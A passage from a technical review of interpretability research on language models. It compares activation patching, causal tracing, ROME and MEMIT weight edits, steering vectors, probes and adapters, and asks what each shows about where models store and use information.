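Meng and colleagues found that restoring a single MLP or attention output in GPT-2 XL had a negligible effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at once, from four below the plotted layer to five above it. Restoring a window of layers can reveal layers that work only in combination, if they all fit inside the window, but it also blurs the curve. If only layer 17 mattered, every window plotted at layers 12 to 21 would contain it, and the curve would show a plateau ten layers wide.

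*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares patching several adjacent layers at once (a window) against patching each layer separately and adding up the effects. Windows gave more pronounced peaks. A sharp peak in a windowed curve therefore comes partly from restoring several layers together, and does not show that the middle layer would have much effect alone.

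The choice of corruption had an even larger effect. On 145 pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda either added noise to the subject or swapped it for a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. The MLP curve had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak hardly stood out with the swap. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

Corrupting the subject with noise may produce inputs unlike any in the model's training and so disturb its normal processing. In a different task, in GPT-2 small, noise made an attention head in the first layer look harmful when other evidence shows that it helps, while swapping the subject for another did not cause this error. The two corruptions also remove different information. Swapping one landmark for another preserves the information that the subject is a landmark, so patching has to restore only what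 distinguishes the two landmarks. Noise can remove both the information that the subject is a landmark and the information about which landmark it is.

However, for some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, the swap gave a sharper peak than noise did. Zhang and Nanda recommend using swaps by default and measuring the difference between the logits of the two answers instead of the probability of one. Measuring probability can miss components that push against the right answer, because a probability already near zero cannot fall much further.

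Meng and colleagues found similar curves when they also corrupted the token after the subject, and when they used noise from a different distribution. But weak noise, at a third of the usual standard deviation, left too small a gap between the clean and noised runs to measure anything. The finding that MLPs in the early and middle layers matter for facts therefore holds across several variations, but the height of the peak depends on the procedure. Hase and colleagues also showed that the peak does not indicate which layer to edit.

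### Writing a state that the model goes on to use

A patch or edit that produces the expected answer may have changed a value the model computes from, or it may only have pushed the model towards that answer. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) built a task where these two possibilities lead to different outputs.

The experiment used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a 28-layer model, fine-tuned to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. A state consists of one of four positions and a hidden bit. The position depends only on which moves have occurred, but the bit also depends on their order, so the model has to keep track of the bit. The rules had two versions, one based on the mathematical group Q8 and the other on D8.

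At layer 12, at the token where the model had just written the bit, they changed the stream so that it encoded the opposite bit:

`h becomes h + Π(μ_new − μ_old)`

`μ_old` and `μ_new` are the average activations in the current state and in the state with the bit flipped. `Π` keeps only the part of their difference that lies within 16 chosen directions out of 3,584. The edit is therefore rank-16, and it leaves the written text unchanged. If the model computes from the edited value, its next bit should be the one the next move produces from the flipped state.

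This happened in 80% of cases under the Q8 rules and in 91% under D8. Edits of the same rank in random directions, or outside the 16 chosen ones, managed about 2%. Two further tests make it unlikely that the edit just supplied an answer:

- With the same edit but a different next move, the predicted bit changed as the rules require.
- Shih and colleagues also inserted an activation from a real run in which the next bit had been the opposite of what the current move requires. The model followed the current move in 80% of cases under Q8 and 90% under D8.

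The same chain of tests succeeded in Mistral-7B, with agreement of 93% and 94%. It failed in the original models and in versions fine-tuned only on final answers, where agreement stayed near chance. A probe could read the bit perfectly at the edited token in all of these models, because the token itself states the bit. Training on the intermediate states made later layers compute from it.

The edit at layer 12 affects the prediction mainly through attention in much later layers. Under Q8, blocking one attention connection in layer 22, from the edited token to the position where the model predicts the next bit, removed 94% of the preference for the edited state. Under D8, removing 69% required blocking four connections in layers 19 to 25. As in the example with the landmarks, an edit at the same token above layer 22 would probably come too late to have much effect under Q8, but Shih and colleagues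 edited only layer 12 and a neighbouring layer.

### Steering vectors many times larger than the natural change

Shih and colleagues then asked whether ordinary steering works the same way. They used function vectors, which represent a task that a prompt demonstrates through examples, such as translating words into Spanish. Researchers build a function vector by finding the few attention heads that contribute most to the task, averaging each head's output at the final token over many prompts, and adding the averages.

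Adding a function vector for the Q8 task at layer 12 produced the intended next state in 64% of new cases, not far below the rank-16 edit's 80%. But the two changes were quite different, with a median cosine similarity of 0.25 and only 6% to 13% of the function vector's squared length within the edit's 16 directions. These measurements don't rule out that the function vector reaches the same register through later layers.

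For ordinary language, they chose one task and layer per model where steering worked well: turning verbs into the past tense in Qwen2.5-7B at layer 7, and translating English into Spanish in Llama-3.1-8B at layer 8. Each of 64 test prompts came in two versions, one with ten correct examples and one with the answers shuffled among the examples. They intervened on the shuffled version at the final token and measured how far the right answer gained on a wrong one. The table gives each gain as a fraction of the gain from copying the correct prompt's state at the chosen layer and every later one:

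| Change at the final token | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt's state at all remaining layers | 1 | 1 |
| Correct prompt's state at the chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector at its usual strength | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Function vector shrunk to the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Random vector as long as the function vector | 0.18 | −0.32 |

The natural change is the difference between the model's states on the correct and shuffled prompts at the chosen layer. Its median length was 2.74 in Qwen and 0.78 in Llama. The function vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long, at 210.8 and 20.2. Steering with them succeeded at a layer where copying in the model's own state from the correct prompt did almost nothing.

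The failed patch does not show that the models lack a transplantable task state. The heads that supplied the function vectors are all at layer 13 or higher, well above the layers where Shih and colleagues intervened. The final token probably holds little information about the task at layer 7 or 8, and attention brings it in later from the examples, which are still shuffled in the patched run. That would explain both the failed patch and the small natural change. The comparison with all remaining layers cannot settle this, because it also overwrites the last layer's state, which directly determines the model's prediction. Patching single layers above 13 would be a better test.

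Given this result, we can't conclude that the model represents the task in the form of a particular vector at layer 7 just because that vector changes the answer there, although this is a common inference. The models also differed in how the vector's direction mattered. In Llama, only the right function vector worked, while in Qwen, the vector for a different task, stretched to the same length, did slightly better than the right one (0.67).

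In 14 combinations of model and steering vector, Shih and colleagues added the vector and subtracted it at a later layer. In every case, the task-specific effect disappeared if they subtracted the vector before about layer 22 to 24 in Qwen or 18 to 25 in Llama, so the vector did not quickly turn into a lasting task state. The register edit supports the stronger reading, that the edit changed a value the model computes from, because its consequences changed correctly with the next move.

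### Task states across many models

Other experiments show that copying a state at a single layer can work. A task vector is the whole state at one layer of a prompt with examples, which then replaces the state at the same layer of a prompt without any. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested task vectors and function vectors on 11 tasks in up to 36 models with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. They tried every layer and compared the best result with the model's score when it saw five examples. The table gives the share of model and task combinations that passed each mark:

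| Part of the five-example score | Function vector, default settings | Function vector, tuned | Task vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 47% | 76% | 69% |
| 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |
| All of it | 12% | 28% | 16% |

Da Silva and colleagues tuned the vector's strength and the number of attention heads used to build it. Their figures favor the methods because they use the best layer for each combination. Even so, some models did not respond at any layer, and the best layer varied widely between models and tasks. Task vectors often did well at their best layer but poorly on average across layers, so a method that works can appear to fail if the layer is badly chosen. They compared the models' architectures, including the number of layers and heads, and found no pattern that explained the differences.

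### Two edits that start to work at different depths

Within a single model, the layer where an edit begins to work can depend on what the edit changes. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, studied how Llama-2-13B, which has 40 layers, chooses between "gave her a book" and "gave a book to her". Each verb favours one form to some degree, and the model also tends to repeat the form used just before. They extracted steering vectors from prompts containing several sentences of one form, then added each vector at the verb of a new sentence, at the layer it was extracted from.

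Before adding a vector, they edited one quantity in it. The first was the verb's bias, b, which runs from 0 to 1 as the preference for the "to" form grows. The second was an error signal, which measures how unexpected the form was for that verb:

`e = b − s, with s = 1 if the earlier sentences used the "to" form and 0 if they did not`

Editing the verb's bias shifted the model's choice as early as layer 5. Editing the error signal had no effect at layer 10 but worked from layer 15 onwards. From layer 5, a probe could identify almost perfectly which form the earlier sentences had used, so the model had that information well before the error edit worked. Zhou and colleagues infer that the model combines the verb's bias with the observed form only later. The unedited vectors fit this account. At layer 10, vectors from the two forms often shifted the choice in the same direction, while from layer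 15 each shifted it towards its own form.

The experiment tested only six layers, so the change could occur anywhere between layers 10 and 15. Because each layer had its own vectors, it is also unclear whether the vector from layer 10 lacks the combined signal or the layers above it fail to respond. An edit can work even at a layer where a probe has difficulty reading the information. Editing the bias worked at layer 5, although a probe there recovered the bias only weakly when tested on verbs it had not seen.

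## Weight edits: why the layer that holds a fact need not be the best one to edit

Meng and colleagues designed ROME on the assumption that the layers to edit to change a model's answer are the ones that carry the fact, as found by causal tracing, a form of patching. Their edits worked, but later experiments showed that edits also work at layers where causal tracing finds little. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where a model keeps a fact.

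### How ROME and MEMIT write a new fact

A ROME edit changes an MLP's second matrix so that it returns a new value for one key. To compute the key for "Louvre", ROME runs the model on the name preceded by each of 50 short snippets of random text and averages the matrix's input at the name's last token. It then uses gradient descent to find a value that makes the model answer "Rome", with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Louvre is a", so that the model still treats the Louvre as a museum.

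The formula for the edit also gives its spillover to other subjects. For any key k, the output of the matrix changes by

`(v* − W·k*) · (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)`

The fraction is 1 for the Louvre's own key, so the matrix returns exactly `v*`. If another museum's key gives a fraction of 0.1, the output for that key changes a tenth as much.

ROME's search for the value runs through all the layers above the edit, so it finds a value that suits whichever layer is edited. Similarly, Sinii and colleagues trained a separate steering vector for each layer.

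Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false facts in GPT-2 XL. The edited model preferred the new answer on nearly every edited prompt and on 96% of paraphrases. On prompts about similar subjects, it preferred the right answer 75% of the time, down from 78% before the edit. When they varied the layer and token, edits carried over to paraphrases best at the last subject token around layer 18, close to layer 15, where the effect measured by tracing had peaked. They took this match as confirmation that MLPs in the middle layers store facts.

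MEMIT, the successor to ROME, can write many facts at once. According to Hase and colleagues, for a single fact it differs from ROME only in spreading the change over several layers. It calculates the total change needed at the highest of these layers, then edits them from lowest to highest, dividing the remaining change equally among the layers left at each step. With five layers, the lowest supplies a fifth of the change, the next supplies a quarter of the remainder, and so on until the highest supplies the rest.

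### Tracing and editing compared fact by fact

The match between layers 15 and 18 is between averages, which could agree even if tracing gave no information about where to edit any particular fact. Hase and colleagues therefore compared tracing and editing fact by fact, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters. They traced each fact and then used ROME to replace it at nine different layers. If the best layer to edit is the one that holds the fact, an edit at a given layer should work better for facts with a large tracing effect there.

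A larger tracing effect at a layer did not predict a more successful edit there. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. For many facts, the tracing effect peaked at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, yet edits at layer 6 had an average rewrite score of 99%.

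They then used regression to ask how much of the variance in rewrite score each factor explains. The choice of layer explained 94.7%, the tracing effect alone 1.6%, and both together 94.8%. The first figure suggests that picking the right layer is crucial, but ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer except the last. Nearly all the variance seems to come from that one layer. The reported errors imply a total variance of about 0.10. If eight layers average 0.98 and the last scores 0, the gap between them alone produces

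`(1/9) · (8/9) · 0.98² ≈ 0.095`

An edit at the last layer has to fail, because ROME makes its change at the subject's last token and no later attention layer can carry that change to the final token. So the 94.7% mostly reflects a limit of the method and doesn't show which of the other eight layers is best to edit.

Nearly every edit below the last layer succeeds, so the scores also leave little variance for the tracing effect to explain. But the tracing effect did no better on measures with more room to vary. For the success of ROME edits on paraphrases, the layer explained 27.9% of the variance, the tracing effect 0.1%, and both together 30.3%. The finding that tracing doesn't help us choose where to edit also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second set of facts, and for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. It is therefore better supported than the finding that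 the choice of layer explains almost all the variance.

### Making the edit more like the trace

Causal tracing restores a fact, which is a different task from replacing one, so Hase and colleagues tried four other editing problems, each closer to tracing in some way. Their example is the Autonomous University of Madrid, which the model correctly places in Spain. Besides ROME and MEMIT, they used ordinary fine-tuning of one or five MLP layers, with a cap on how much each weight could change.

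| Editing problem | Aim of the edit | Variance explained by layer (ROME) | Most that tracing adds, any method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (the original) | Answer "Sweden" | 94.7% | 0.2 points |
| Tracing Reversal | Give the answer that noise on the subject produces | 29.4% | 1.5 points |
| Fact Erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 85.7% | 0.3 points |
| Fact Amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 88.0% | 1.1 points |
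| Fact Forcing | Answer "Spain" despite noise on the subject | 42.2% | 3.2 points |

Tracing added next to nothing even for erasing a fact, where knowing the fact's location would seem most useful. The only clear link was for Fact Forcing with fine-tuning; with ROME, tracing added 0.3 points on the same problem. Hase and colleagues attribute the link to the noisy input, which Fact Forcing and causal tracing both use but the other editing problems don't.

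They explain the overall result by saying that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". An edit at one layer could then override what five or ten others contribute. But they find this puzzling, because swapping a transformer's layers badly damages it, so it should matter where information enters the residual stream.

ROME's search for a value vector explains much of why an edit can work at a layer other than the one that holds the fact. ROME finds a new vector for whichever layer is edited, so the layers don't need to be interchangeable. Each layer only needs some possible output that the layers above it turn into the new answer.

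### Optimised edits at random places

A careful search can make many places in a model look equally good to edit. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) showed this for attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention sublayer. Wang and Veitch worked with Alpaca-7B, an older model with 1,024 heads, and 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Following earlier work, they used probes to find the 16 heads that best separated true answers from false ones.

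Adding difference-of-means vectors at these 16 heads made the model's answers more truthful and informative. Doing the same at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. This is weaker evidence that the first 16 are special than it seems, because the probes and the vectors both depend on the same activations. A head that separates true from false answers poorly will also give a noisy vector.

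Wang and Veitch then trained the best edit they could at each set of heads. As in ROME, the edit adds a fixed direction with a strength that depends on the input. Editing random heads often worked as well as editing the selected ones, and both came close to editing all heads. They also trained edits at 24 randomly chosen single heads. Five of these matched the result of editing all heads, and none of those five heads had a high probe accuracy.

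The other 19 fell short, so location does matter when the edit is small enough. The selected heads also kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions. But the study covers only one behaviour in one model, and it examines heads rather than layers. It does show that an edit's success in one place means little unless it is compared with edits of the same quality elsewhere.

### Choosing a layer in newer models

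If edits work at many layers, one fixed layer might work for all facts. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, tested this in GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 3 12B, a Google model from 2025. They edited each fact at every layer with a refined version of ROME, then compared the best layer for each fact with the single layer that did best on average.

On three of the five datasets, the fixed layer's accuracy on the edited prompt was at most about 0.02 below the best layer's. The largest gaps were on WikiBio, a set of longer biographical texts, where the fixed layer scored 0.83 against 0.89 in GPT-2 XL and 0.85 against 0.93 in Gemma 3. Even these gaps are probably overstated, because choosing the best of 48 layers after seeing the results favors layers that scored well partly by chance.

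The best fixed layer depends on what one measures. These are the winners on one dataset of questions and answers, counting layers from 0:

| Measure | GPT-2 XL (48 layers) | Llama 2 7B (32 layers) | Gemma 3 12B (48 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New answer on the edited prompt | 19 | 10 | 18 |
| New answer on a paraphrase | 17 | 6 | 40 |
| Unrelated answers unchanged | 47 | 3 | 11 |
| Questions that follow from the new fact | 29 | 12 | 22 |

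Some of these best layers are only slightly better than others. In Llama 2, the best layer scored 0.967 on the edited prompt, while three layers picked at random averaged 0.958. Editing layer 47 of GPT-2 XL leaves unrelated answers alone because it is the last layer, where a ROME edit can hardly change anything. In Gemma 3, though, the layer where the new fact best survives paraphrasing is far from the one that scores best on the original prompt.

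On average, causal tracing picks better layers than chance, but on WikiBio its choices scored only 0.69 in GPT-2 XL and 0.68 in Gemma 3. Datta and colleagues propose choosing layers by gradients instead. For each layer, they compute how its weights would have to change to make the old answer more likely and how they would have to change for the new answer, and multiply the two:

`score of layer l = sum over facts of (gradient for old answer at l) · (gradient for new answer at l)`

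A gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in the weights, so this score is closer to a measure of downstream gain than of storage. Choosing layers by this score usually worked better than choosing them by tracing. On WikiBio, it raised the editing score in GPT-2 XL from 0.69 to 0.75, still well below the 0.83 of the best fixed layer. The method also relies on an ad hoc step that discards layers with unusually extreme gradient scores before choosing.

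Editing practice only partly reflects these results. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) assumes that different facts reside in different layers, picks the layer whose MLP responds most strongly to the fact, and edits that layer and its two neighbours. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) instead defines the "decisive layer" as the one where an intervention steers the model most effectively towards the new answer. This definition fits the evidence better because it does not imply that the fact is stored in that layer.

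In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a learned editor for a multimodal Gemma 3 model succeeded in 94.8% of cases when it edited the last three layers, 95.2% when it edited layers chosen by causal tracing, and 96.0% when it chose the layers for each input. On a finer test of generalisation, the scores were 70.9, 75.0 and 76.3 respectively, so the choice of layer again mattered more for generalisation than for the edited prompt. The last layers worked fairly well, probably because this editor, unlike ROME, does not have to act through the subject's token.

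### Edits that hold up under other questions and retraining

The strongest case for locating a fact before editing it comes from tests of whether the old fact is really gone. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed et al., 2024) distinguishes two ways of choosing which components to edit. Output tracing, which includes causal tracing, identifies components that affect the answer. The other method identifies the MLPs where the model first retrieves the fact, before later components extract it and turn it into an answer.

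In Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, they edited facts about which sport an athlete plays. To find the lookup layers, they trained a probe to predict the sport at every layer and chose the layers where its accuracy rose steeply. They then fine-tuned only the MLPs in those layers to give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. For comparison, they fine-tuned an equal number of weights in the components identified by output tracing.

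Two tests separated the methods:

- They asked for the athlete's sport in a multiple-choice question, a format they had not used for the edit. Edits at the lookup layers carried over much better, beating the other choices by more than 40% in how often the model gave the new answer.
- They retrained the edited model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. After edits guided by causal tracing, up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts came back. After edits at the lookup layers, about 20% did.

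After the edits based on output tracing, probes could still decode the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers. This suggests that an edit to the extraction step can change the answer in one format while leaving the old fact in the residual stream, where another format or a little retraining can recover it. The probe evidence is partly circular because Guo and colleagues also used probes to choose the lookup layers, but the multiple-choice and retraining tests do not have this problem.

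The advantage was much smaller when they changed every athlete in one sport to golf. The retraining test was informative only for the selected athletes, because on a set of more varied facts the old answers did not come back whichever components they had edited. Still, the results fit those of Hase and colleagues better than they first appear to, because Guo and colleagues agree that causal tracing is a poor guide to where to edit. Editing the components it picks out is often no better than training the whole model. Guo and colleagues add that a different way of locating the fact helps if the edit has to survive new questions and retraining, a kind of robustness that a rewrite score does not measure.

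### Three maps of where typos do their damage

The same issue arises when choosing which layers to repair. If typos make a model fail at a maths problem, one might look for the layers where the typos change the activations most, where restoring the clean activations corrects the answer, or where some extra training helps. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) mapped all three in five models with 3.8 to 9 billion parameters, using school maths problems with typos, scanning errors, misplaced spaces, random capitals, misheard words or homophones.

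For the first map, they averaged the activations over the tokens of a problem and compared the clean and noisy versions:

`divergence at layer l = 1 − cosine similarity (clean average at l, noisy average at l)`

The models fell into two groups. In Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2-9B, the divergence was large at the input and then shrank, usually losing 20% to 60% of its size by the last layer. Labiosa and colleagues call this pattern spike-and-suppress. In Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2.5, the divergence started small and grew with depth, which they call late accumulation. But even these models removed more than a third of the divergence caused by homophones.

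Late accumulation was stronger in larger models. In Qwen2.5, the divergence in the deepest third of the layers was 1.6 times that in the first third with 1.5 billion parameters, 2.9 times with 7 billion and 4.1 times with 14 billion. So models differ even in whether a disturbance grows or shrinks as it passes through the layers.

### Where patching rescues the answer

The second map shows how often restoring the clean activations at one layer rescues a problem that the noise had made the model fail. Labiosa and colleagues also restored all layers at once and required this to rescue at least 80% of the problems. Of the five models, only Phi-3.5 (100%) and Llama-3 (90%) passed. In both, restoring a single layer worked best in early layers, at layers 1 to 8 in Phi-3.5 and at layer 1 in Llama-3. The rank correlation between divergence and rescue across layers was −0.88 in Phi-3.5 and −0.72 in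 Llama-3, so restoring a layer tended to work better where the noise had moved the activations less.

Neighbouring layers behave so similarly that Labiosa and colleagues estimate these correlations effectively rest on about 3 to 5 independent observations per model. Also, in Llama-3 the divergence rises with depth while the rescue rate falls, so the two would correlate negatively whatever caused those trends.

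The experimental set-up may partly explain the fall. The model writes out its reasoning over many tokens, and each new token attends to the problem's tokens at every layer. If the patch restores the problem's activations from layer 20 upwards, the new tokens still attend to noisy activations in the layers below. An early patch leaves much less noise, so it would tend to work better regardless of where the important processing happens.

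The result for Phi-3.5 is harder to interpret. Labiosa and colleagues describe its divergence as large in the early layers, where patching also works best, which would suggest a positive correlation. But a correlation of −0.88 requires the divergence to be lower at layers 1 to 8 than at later layers. The larger Qwen2.5 model (14 billion parameters) also passed the check. In that model, patching worked about equally well in the first and middle thirds of the layers (73% and 71%) and best at layer 23 of 48.

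### Adapters and cascade disruption

For the third map, Labiosa and colleagues trained low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights, on noisy problems with correct solutions. Each adapter covered about five neighbouring layers. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the three models whose results they consider usable. It leaves out Mistral and Gemma because Mistral's training went wrong, apparently from too high a learning rate, and no adapter had much effect on Gemma.

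| Layers with an adapter | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | −1.4 | −0.6 | −2.5 |
| 5–9 | −0.9 | −4.0 | −6.4 |
| 10–14 (Qwen: 8–11) | −5.3 | −7.8 | not trained |
| 15–19 | −3.5 | −3.4 | −2.7 |
| 20–24 (Qwen: 20–23) | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| 27–31 (Qwen: 24–27) | +0.2 | +0.3 | +1.1 |
| All layers | −8.6 | −13.6 | −9.9 |
| All layers, problems without noise | −8.1 | −14.1 | −11.4 |

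In all three models that Labiosa and colleagues tested, adapters do the most harm in the middle layers and the least in the deepest. They conclude that the layers their diagnostics pick are the most harmful places for an adapter, but for patching, their table supports only a weaker claim. In Phi-3.5, patching picks layers 1 to 8, where adapters lowered performance by about one point, while the worst adapter sits at layers 10 to 14. In Llama-3, the worst window in the table overlaps with the layers that patching favours, but when they repeated the experiment and added layers 10 to 14, an adapter there caused a drop of 12.2 points. The correlation between the patching and adapter maps is +0.48 in Phi-3.5 and −0.64 in Llama-3, and neither is statistically significant.

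They attribute the harm to cascade disruption. A patch inserts exactly the right activation for one input, but an adapter has to learn a general correction and apply it to every input, including clean ones that needed none. Every later layer then receives an altered stream and computes a different result. To test this, they ran clean problems through the models with and without each adapter. The activations were identical below the adapter but differed at every layer from the adapter upwards, and the total difference was largest for the earliest adapters.

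The mechanism surely exists, but it is less clear whether it explains the table. Total disruption is summed over all later layers, so early adapters would score high even if they disturbed each layer no more than later adapters do. In all three models, the adapters at layers 0 to 4 also do much less harm than those in the middle, though they should do the most if total disruption determined the harm. More disruption correlated with lower accuracy in each of the four models tested (−0.43 to −0.66), but with six adapters per model, none of these correlations is significant.

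The adapters may also be a poor measure of repair. Adapting all layers lowered accuracy about as much on clean problems as on noisy ones, so most of the loss has little to do with typos. The training seems to have made the models worse at maths in general, and the third map may mainly show the depths at which such training does damage. Most adapters had almost no effect on multiple-choice questions. Labiosa and colleagues suggest that the damage builds up over a long written solution, and that a single-letter answer is too short for this to happen.

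An earlier round of the same experiments had pointed to a different best place for the adapter, but it limited answers to 100 tokens. The limit cut off many solutions before the final number, and the scoring counted these as empty, which favoured any adapter that made the model write less. Under this limit, an adapter at layers 15 to 19 of Phi-3.5 appeared to raise accuracy by 7.3 points. With a limit of 512 tokens, the same adapter lowered accuracy by 3.5 points.

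## Probing and steering compared in the same model

Several studies from 2026 measured probe accuracy and steering effect across the layers of the same model, and found that probe accuracy was a poor guide to where steering works best. A common way to choose a steering layer is to train a probe at every layer and steer where the probe is most accurate, which assumes that a property is easiest to change where it is easiest to detect. Some other measurements of the same activations predict good steering layers fairly well.

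### Why probe accuracy rises early and stays high

Billa's probes for Gemma-2-2B covered five kinds of one-word answer: sums, geography, sequences such as the days of the week, word changes such as opposites and plurals, and analogies. The probes were more than 93% accurate at every layer.

Such high accuracy is less surprising, even at the first layer, because the answers follow from the words of the prompt. "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," is enough to work out "Thursday", and a classifier with 2,304 inputs can learn that connection itself, even at a layer where the model has not yet made it. Billa also trained a stronger probe, a small network that corrects the activation and then passes it through the model's output matrix. At its best layer, this probe got every geography question right, although the model answered only 60% of them correctly. For sequences, the figures were 95% and 78%,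 and for sums 90% and 66%. The activations may contain some of these answers without the model using them, but the probe probably learned others during its own training.

Uneven groups can also inflate a probe's accuracy. Billa built the steering vector for sequences by comparing 10 prompts whose answer was "November" with 423 others. If the probe had to separate the same two groups, as Billa's description suggests, it could have scored 98% by always choosing the larger one.

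Once probe accuracy is high, it tends to stay high, because the stream keeps information unless a later layer deletes it. The accuracy curve then ends in a plateau, where the highest point depends on noise. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows how misleading this can be. Jiang trained small four-layer models on simple tasks, including tracking how deeply brackets are nested, and probes for the depth reached exactly 100% accuracy at two to four consecutive layers. For Mamba, an architecture that carries a running state through the text instead of using attention, the "best" layer was 2 in some training runs and 3 in others. When the probe's direction was removed at one of these layers, the model lost 12% to 14% of its accuracy above chance, but removing it at the other had no effect. Averaging the runs would make this difference look like random variation in the model. Jiang avoids the problem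 by taking the lowest layer whose accuracy is within half a percentage point of the maximum.

The plateau starts earlier for some properties than for others. Probes could already decode nesting depth, the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones, at the first layer of Jiang's transformer. In the same architecture, probes for whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones improved gradually from layer to layer.

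### Emotions in three models that take text, sound and images

In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) compared the probing and steering curves in three small models that accept text, sound and images. They computed a difference-of-means vector for each emotion at every layer and removed the two directions along which the activations vary most. They scaled the vector to 12% of the activation's length before adding it, so the relative dose was the same at every layer, which few sweeps achieve. Each model wrote up to 80 tokens, and a separate classifier estimated how strongly the text expressed the emotion.

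| Model | Layers | Probe peak (relative depth) | Steering peak (relative depth) | Correlation of the curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 (1.00) | 20 (0.74) | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 (0.81) | 15 (0.48) | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 (0.29) | 19 (0.54) | 0.36 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the best steering layer stays in a narrow band in every model, while the best probing layer can be almost anywhere. Much of this contrast depends on MiniCPM, where steering hardly worked. Adding the joy vector at four of its layers at once changed the classifier's estimate by 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.12. When a curve is close to zero, its highest point is weak evidence of where steering works best. In the two models that responded, the probe peaks are 0.19 apart in relative depth and the steering peaks are 0.26 apart, so the steering peaks are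 no more stable than the probe peaks.

Under a rule set in advance, the probing and steering curves counted as dissociated if their correlation was below 0.30 or their peaks were at least five layers apart. The curves in all three models counted as dissociated only because their peaks were far enough apart. Their correlations were at least 0.30, so layers where the probe did better also tended to be better for steering.

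Their most striking figure is that steering was about 26 times as strong in the middle of Qwen as at the probe's best layer. It comes from this comparison, in which they steered the answers to 30 prompts towards joy:

| Layers steered | Change in joy | 95% interval | Change with a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 together | +0.55 | 0.39 to 0.69 | −0.10 |
| 18 only | +0.15 | −0.004 to 0.31 | −0.07 |
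| 27 only (probe peak) | +0.02 | −0.08 to 0.13 | +0.02 |

The 26-fold gap is between steering four layers, each at the full dose, and steering one. Comparing two single layers gives a ratio of about 7. That ratio is very uncertain, because both single-layer intervals include zero. If the true effect at layer 27 were 0.10, which is well within its interval, the ratio would be 1.5. The difference between the two effects is a better measure, at 0.13, or about 0.22 after subtracting the effect of the random vectors.

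A larger sweep supports the main point better than this comparison does. With 100 generations per layer for each emotion and strength, steering increased joy most at layer 18 (+0.19) and had an effect close to zero in layers 0 to 5 and 25 to 27. The largest effects for anger and sadness were only 0.08 and 0.04. When GPT-5.5 judged texts produced by steering four layers at once, it found a clear change for joy (+0.25) and almost none for the other two emotions (+0.02 each). So the evidence that steering works poorly in Qwen's last layers comes mostly from joy.

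Wang and colleagues trained these probes on sound or images and tested them on text, where the best accuracies were about 56%, with 20% expected by chance. The curve therefore measures how similarly the model represents emotions in sound, images and text, and a probe trained on text might peak at a different layer. The curve had almost levelled off by layer 20, where it reached 95% of its maximum and where steering worked best at this dose. Jiang's rule of taking the lowest layer near the maximum would have picked this layer if its tolerance had been loosened to 5%, whereas taking the peak of the curve would have picked the wrong one.

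A vector added at layer 27, the last layer, can affect the output only directly, because no later layers process it. Wang and colleagues found with the logit lens that the word for the emotion typically enters the top 50 predicted tokens at layer 23. They suggest that steering works best when the emotion is already readable but the model's choice of words is not yet fixed, and they propose a formula that combines readability with the number of layers remaining.

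### One-word answers and the logit lens

Billa compared trained probes with the logit lens. For each layer of Gemma-2-2B, Billa counted how often the logit lens ranked the right answer first in the whole vocabulary. This accuracy is the main part of what Billa calls the Linear Accessibility Profile. The other two parts are the gap between the logit lens and the stronger probe, and how sensitive the output is to small random changes at that layer.

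For all five kinds of answer, logit-lens accuracy was zero up to layer 15 and then rose steeply between layers 18 and 24. The effect of steering followed a similar curve, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.87. The table gives the rise in the probability of the target word at the layer that each method chooses, counting layers from 0:

| Kind of answer | Best of all 26 layers | Highest logit-lens accuracy, last layer excluded | Always layer 24 | Most accurate trained probe |
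|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
| Word changes | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.243 | not tested |
| Analogies | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 | not tested |
| Sums | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.113 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

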